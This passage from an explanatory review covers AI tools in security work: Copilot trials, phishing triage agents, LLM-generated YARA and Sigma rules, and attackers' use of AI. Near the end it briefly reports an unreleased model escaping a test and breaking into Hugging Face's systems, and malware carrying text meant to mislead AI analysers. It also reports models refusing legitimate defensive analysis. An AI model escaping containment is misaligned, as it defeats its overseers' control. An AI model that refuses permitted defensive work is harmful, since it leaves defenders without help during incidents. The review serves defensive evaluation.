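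Novices using Security Copilot were 35% more accurate and 26% faster. They gained more than the experts, as did the novices in the reverse-engineering trial by Basque and colleagues. Higher figures are still in circulation. The 73% in the headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* comes from an early draft, and the researchers later revised that result, which was for questions about the right response, to 43%.

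The summary scores are less reliable than the other results. An LLM counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained, but it wasn't asked to look for false claims, so invented details didn't lower the score. Participants could also paste in Copilot's own summary. Even without Copilot, novices included more facts than professionals, which suggests that the count reflects thoroughness more than expertise. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot does, whereas a working analyst first has to find out which questions to ask.

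Users' impressions of the time saved were unreliable. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer. Some people in the control group gave up early, so 5 minutes understates the time saved, but the gap is a good reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found similar gains, with accuracy 35% higher and tasks completed in 31% less time. But the tasks were login and device problems, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the tool helps people judge threats.

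### Filtering phishing reports

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent that judges emails employees report as suspicious. Each of 167 outside analysts sorted 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, another got the emails in the agent's order without knowing it, and the control group got them in random order. In the trial, the agent helped analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

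The 6.5-fold gain assumes that analysts never look at the emails the agent labels harmless. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the rest. When analysts went through the whole queue, those who saw the agent's verdicts took 51 seconds per email and the control group took 57, a difference that could be due to chance. The 6.5 figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was true on the original 93 emails. The gain falls to 3.1-fold if a fifth of the emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

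An agent with 80% recall hides 20 of every 100 malicious emails from analysts. Analysts wrongly clear about 10 of the remaining 80, so they catch about 70, compared with 79 for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups of just over 50 people are too small to rule out a real drop in detection. Precision rose from 42% to 88%, so analysts raised far fewer false alarms.

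Bono had to add mistakes to the agent's verdicts to test how people respond to them. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, while the control group, which saw no verdict, missed the same kind of email 17% of the time. Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing "harmless" verdicts and should skip them. But the control group's results show that people can catch most of these emails when they don't see a verdict. A company could hide the verdict until the analyst has decided, at least for a sample of emails, although this would lose some of the time saved.

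### Organisations that chose to adopt Copilot

In their 2024 study of live use, Bono and colleagues matched 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 that did not, based on industry, country and Microsoft licences. In the third month after adoption, the adopters' resolution times were 30% lower relative to the others', a result that only just reached statistical significance. There was no significant difference in the first two months.

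*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) examined errors as well as speed. Three months after adoption, the chance that an organisation had to reopen a closed incident was 68% lower, but this result excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. With those included, the reduction is 19% and no longer statistically significant. Counting reopened incidents also misses any mistakes that nobody later notices.

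Both results could partly reflect other changes at the time of adoption, such as new hires. The organisations that expect to gain most from Copilot are also the most likely to pay for it, so others should expect smaller gains even if Copilot caused all of the measured improvement.

### Complaints from outside Microsoft

Microsoft employees ran all of these Copilot studies, and there is much less evidence from elsewhere. Deason and colleagues mention a 2024 thesis by Openime Oniagbi, who tested LLM agents on first-level triage in a simulated SOC. The agents sped up triage and reduced the mental load on analysts, but worked better as assistants than alone. CrowdStrike sells a Malware Analysis Agent and says the agent helped the company detect every attack in a 2025 evaluation by the nonprofit MITRE. That result is for the company's whole product, so it doesn't show how much the agent contributed.

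In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) is mainly concerned with accuracy and wants stronger evidence before an AI agent may close an alert. Vuksan is a co-founder of ReversingLabs, which sells file analysis. His example is the 3CX breach of 2023, in which attackers hid malware in a genuine, signed release of a business phone program. An agent that trusted the publisher's signature would have quickly closed the alert by mistake.

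Cost and confidentiality would remain concerns even if every verdict were right. AGID (2026), Italy's digital agency, reports that an agent running GPT-5.4 reconstructed a complete multi-stage infection and identified the type of malware by itself. The agency was satisfied with the analysis but doubted that it could keep relying on cloud models, because of the cost and because some samples are confidential. Google says that its private scanning service does not share samples or use them to train external models, which addresses part of the confidentiality concern.

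Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to using Copilot. The Microsoft 365 E5 subscription now includes it, according to Microsoft's brochure *Security Copilot*. This could make later studies of live use more informative, since adopters would no longer be only those willing to pay extra.

The gain in live use appeared only in the third month. Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations first had to learn how to fit Copilot into their work. The professionals in the 2024 trial had none of their usual tools, so the trial did not measure how much Copilot adds to a well-equipped SOC.

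One worry is that junior staff will lose the routine work they learn from. None of these studies followed analysts for long enough to test this, but a result from the phishing trial hints at it. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught a larger share of malicious emails than their seniors, by 8 to 9 percentage points. Bono attributes this to juniors spending more of their working day sorting reported emails. If he is right, juniors do better because they get more practice, and they would lose most of that practice to the agent.

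## Detection rules, threat reports and the balance between attackers and defenders

Analysing malware protects people only once somebody turns the findings into a working detection. For the fake invoice viewer, the analyst might write this YARA rule:

```yara
rule invoice_viewer_stealer
{
  strings:
    $file = "inv_cache.tmp"
    $loop = { 8D 04 11 30 04 0E 41 3B CF 7C F5 }
  condition:
    $file and $loop
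}
```

The first pattern is the name of the file where the malware collects stolen passwords. The second is the machine code for the decryption loop in the function shown earlier. The rule flags a program only if it contains both. Because packing hides both patterns, the rule works only on the unpacked program or the computer's memory.

The rule may be too narrow. If the malware's author renames the file, or the compiler keeps the key in a different part of the processor, one pattern disappears and the rule misses the new version. The analyst could use wildcards for the bytes most likely to change, or replace "and" with "or". But then the rule may be too broad, because harmless programs can contain a similar loop, and a company that gets hundreds of false alarms will switch the rule off.

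People also struggle to write rules that catch malware without flagging harmless files. In *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (2020), three analysts wrote rules for 24 malware families. The rules were supposed to flag less than 0.1% of harmless files. One expert spent 78 minutes on a rule for the Baldr family, and it flagged 11.8% of harmless files.

### Valid rules and useful rules

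*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares detection rules written by an LLM agent with rules written by people. The researchers work for Sublime Security, the email security company that built the agent. The rules detect malicious emails and are written in the company's own format, not YARA or Sigma. The researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's knowledge base, gave the agent an email that the missing rule would have caught, and asked it for a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails.

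The agent needed one to three attempts to write a valid rule, at a cost of $1.51 to $5.13. Across the 11 pairs with published results, the agent's rules made 740 correct detections and the human rules made 3,345. The agent's rules raised 16 false alarms and the human rules raised 66, about 2% of alerts in each case, so the agent's rules were narrower but no more precise. All 16 of the agent's false alarms came from a rule for emails imitating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the only one that caught more malicious emails than its human counterpart. The agent was at a disadvantage because it saw a single email, while the human authors knew many examples of each attack.

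Bertiger and colleagues score each rule as follows, where $T$ is the number of correct detections, $F$ the number of false alarms and $U$ the number of correct detections that no other rule made:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{T}{T+F} + \frac{U}{T+F}\right).$$

Missed emails don't lower this score. The agent's rule for fake voicemail messages found 6 malicious emails and scored 0.92, while the human-written rule found 304 and scored 0.83.

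Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model*, tested YARA rules and rules for the source-code scanner Semgrep. GPT-4o wrote both sets to detect malicious Python packages, which attackers publish in the hope that programmers will install them. Rules that don't compile can't detect anything, and letting the model read the compiler's error messages and try again raised recall from 57% to 84%.

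The complete system reached 92% recall and 85% precision, but 65 of its 452 YARA rules matched no malicious package, and 80% matched fewer than ten. The precision figure is misleading because the test set had 1,633 malicious packages and only 500 harmless ones. The harmless ones were among the most popular Python packages, and the published figures imply that the rules flagged about 260 of them, too many for any software company to block packages on that basis. In a separate test, rules written from two packages in each group of similar malware caught 90% of the other packages in those groups. This is some evidence that the rules work on new variants, though the variants tested were similar by design.

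### Testing on harmless programs

A simple remedy is to run every rule on harmless programs and discard the rules that flag any. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trident* with rules that look for behaviour in sandbox reports. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples. The team kept 8,648 that ran properly, matched the malware they came from and flagged none of 7,006 harmless programs. One rejected rule looked for programs that change the computer's internet proxy settings, which 158 of the harmless programs also did.

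On samples from the following year, the remaining rules had 94.2% recall and a 1.6% false-positive rate. When Gemini judged sandbox reports directly, its false-positive rate was 8.8%. A majority vote among the rules, Gemini and a conventional classifier did best, with 96.4% recall and a 0.03% false-positive rate. If 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, as in the earlier example, precision is about 37% with the rules alone and 97% with the vote.

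These samples date from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data may have included information about them. The team therefore repeated the test with malware from 2026, and the new rules caught 93.9% of 589 samples that Gemini had not used to write the rules. The team had no new harmless programs to test, so the low false-positive rate still needs to be confirmed on current software.

Most of the malware that the rules missed had crashed in the sandbox or hidden its behaviour there. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which an LLM reads the record of a run that ended early and writes a YARA rule that the sandbox's debugger uses to get past the malware's evasion check.

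Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) report in *GenTI* that their LLM system for network-traffic inspection rules raised detection of unseen attacks from 45% to 87.4% and cut false positives from 8.5% to 2.3%. Even a 2.3% rate could produce many false alarms on a busy network.

### Sigma rules and live tests

Researchers often score Sigma rules without running them on logs. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained small models on public Sigma rules and tested them on 188 others. One task was to detect the download tool curl reading files from the local disk. The general-purpose model gpt-oss:20b wrote a valid rule with suitable log fields but left out the condition that the program must be curl, so the rule would flag any program started with a link to a local file.

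The best Sigma-Hunter model scored 8.17 out of 10 and gpt-oss:20b scored 7.88. That difference means little, because gpt-oss:20b was also the judge and the prompts contained hints taken from the correct rules. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) also uses an LLM as judge. One model drafts a Sigma rule and another criticises it, for up to five rounds. The second model can catch a missing condition, but it cannot determine from the rule alone how many harmless events the rule would flag in a particular company.

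In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested agents' detections by running them on logs. They staged attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems, recorded them alongside ordinary activity, and gave agents the threat reports the attacks were based on. Each agent had to write a Sigma rule and a working search query. The finished detection counted for 65% of the score, and intermediate steps, such as finding the right report, counted for the rest.

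Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, at 0.637 out of 1. The average score was 0.585 for attacks on Linux but 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where the agent had to connect events from several logs. These scores don't show how well the detections would work on new attacks, because agents could test their queries on the same logs that the team used for grading. The models also predate GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

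An exercise by the security company LimaCharlie shows why live testing matters. Botelho (2026), in *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, had Claude examine a malware sample without running it and write eight detection rules. Claude then set up a Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud, installed LimaCharlie's monitoring software and ran the malware. Four of the eight rules did not fire. Claude investigated and corrected them, and all eight fired when it ran the malware again. The cloud machine cost about $0.36, not counting the Claude subscription.

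LimaCharlie sells the platform used in the exercise, and Botelho found that no two runs with the same prompts gave identical output. Rules also pass most easily when tested on the sample they were written from. An analyst needs other samples and other logs to find out whether the rules catch the next version of the malware and avoid false alarms on ordinary computers.

### Facts from threat reports

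Many detection rules begin with another team's report, so a misreading of the report can end up in the rule. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 350 reports on hacking groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas earlier studies had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs. The models had to identify the group, the start date of its campaign, the vulnerabilities it exploited and how it gained access.

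The models named the right group in 87 to 89% of cases, but got both the group and the date right in only 72 to 77%. They missed 10 to 13% of the vulnerabilities, and about three in ten of those they listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues explain that real reports also mention a group's earlier attacks and other groups' methods, which the models confuse with the attack being reported. A company that relies on a list with these errors may patch the wrong software first.

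The paper also calls the models inconsistent, but its evidence for this is weak for reading reports, because the uncertainty range of each score over ten repeated runs was at most two percentage points wide. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 13 to 28 percentage points on average, depending on the type of fact. An automated system therefore cannot simply keep the confident answers and send the rest to an analyst.

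Those models are now old, but later work has not removed the concern. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, agree that models are still unreliable, but mainly blame the fragmented and constantly changing material. They found that fixes for specific kinds of failure helped significantly. The CTI-REALM results are similar. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 out of 1 for finding and explaining the relevant reports, but only 0.56 for identifying the attackers' techniques. Expert-written notes doubled the smaller GPT-5-Mini's score for techniques, from 0.22 to 0.44.

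Some readers now dismiss any report that looks as if an LLM wrote it. G DATA's *When LLMs erode trust* (2026) argues that authorship does not matter, because using an LLM neither makes a well-researched report worse nor explains why a bad one is bad. That is right in principle, but fluent writing used to be some sign of an author's effort, and readers can no longer rely on it.

### Attackers with the same models

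Defenders have some advantages. A security company can run a model on every suspicious file it receives, and one good rule can protect all its customers within hours. Software makers can also look for flaws in their own source code, while outsiders usually have only the binary.

So far, AI does not seem to have made malware much more successful. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that only 12 of 405 malware samples linked to AI had reached computers in real use. The security company Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 files that matched its AI-focused YARA rules between February 2025 and February 2026. But it found them in malware collections, so the total is weak evidence about successful attacks, and it also depends on how broad the rules are.

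Unit 42's count has limits too. Twelve in 405 is 3%, which is low only if the rate for ordinary malware is higher. The count also covers only samples that somebody could link to AI, which is hard once a program is compiled. Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, describes typical signs of AI in scripts, such as emojis and uniform comments, which do not survive compilation (interview in Zorz, 2026, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*). Kaye has not knowingly reverse engineered malware written entirely by AI in that job, but now sees advertising-fraud campaigns with hundreds of apps rather than tens.

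The skill that helps analysts can also help attackers. An agent that can understand the private programs in SRE-Bench can also search commercial software for vulnerabilities without the source code. It can compare a program before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update fixed, then help attack organisations that have not installed it. Kaye says AI is giving companies less time to patch. Even if a software maker finds the flaw first, its customers remain exposed until they install the update.

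Attackers can also often check their work more easily than analysts can. Saul and colleagues note that malware developers upload early versions to public scanning services and change the code until nothing flags it. An AI agent is well suited to such trial and error. Some malware now carries text meant to mislead AI analysis. In tests by Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, the most effective text worked in about 35% of runs.

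Defenders can get the strongest models first, but the lead is short. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how far the models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones. Anyone can run a downloaded model privately and remove its safeguards. Early access therefore gives defenders roughly half a year to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without restrictions. That time is useful to a company that installs updates within days, but much less so to a hospital whose equipment goes years without an update.

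### When the model refuses the analyst

Safeguards are meant to stop models from helping attackers, but a request to decode malware or explain an exploit can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an opinion piece for Talos, describes how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and having to switch to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response.

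How often models refuse depends on the task. When Saul and colleagues had Gemini judge 500 malware sandbox reports, it blocked only three. But GPT-6 Astra refused many of the SRE-Bench binaries when its public safeguards were on. An analyst may therefore have no trouble with routine triage but meet refusals on the difficult files where she most needs help.

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by giving vetted defenders fewer restrictions. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people and companies that verify their identity use its models for security work with fewer refusals. In November, Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that it offers the same underlying model in two versions. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while cybersecurity organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

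These programmes help established security teams most. A freelance researcher may find it harder to qualify, and a company that first applies during a break-in may get access too late. Vetted access also doesn't help a team that cannot send confidential samples to a cloud service.

Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. He also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, but this is too optimistic for hard reverse engineering. GLM-5.2, which helped Hugging Face, did not fully solve any of the SRE-Bench binaries. A team that plans to rely on such a model should test it on the team's own difficult samples before an emergency.
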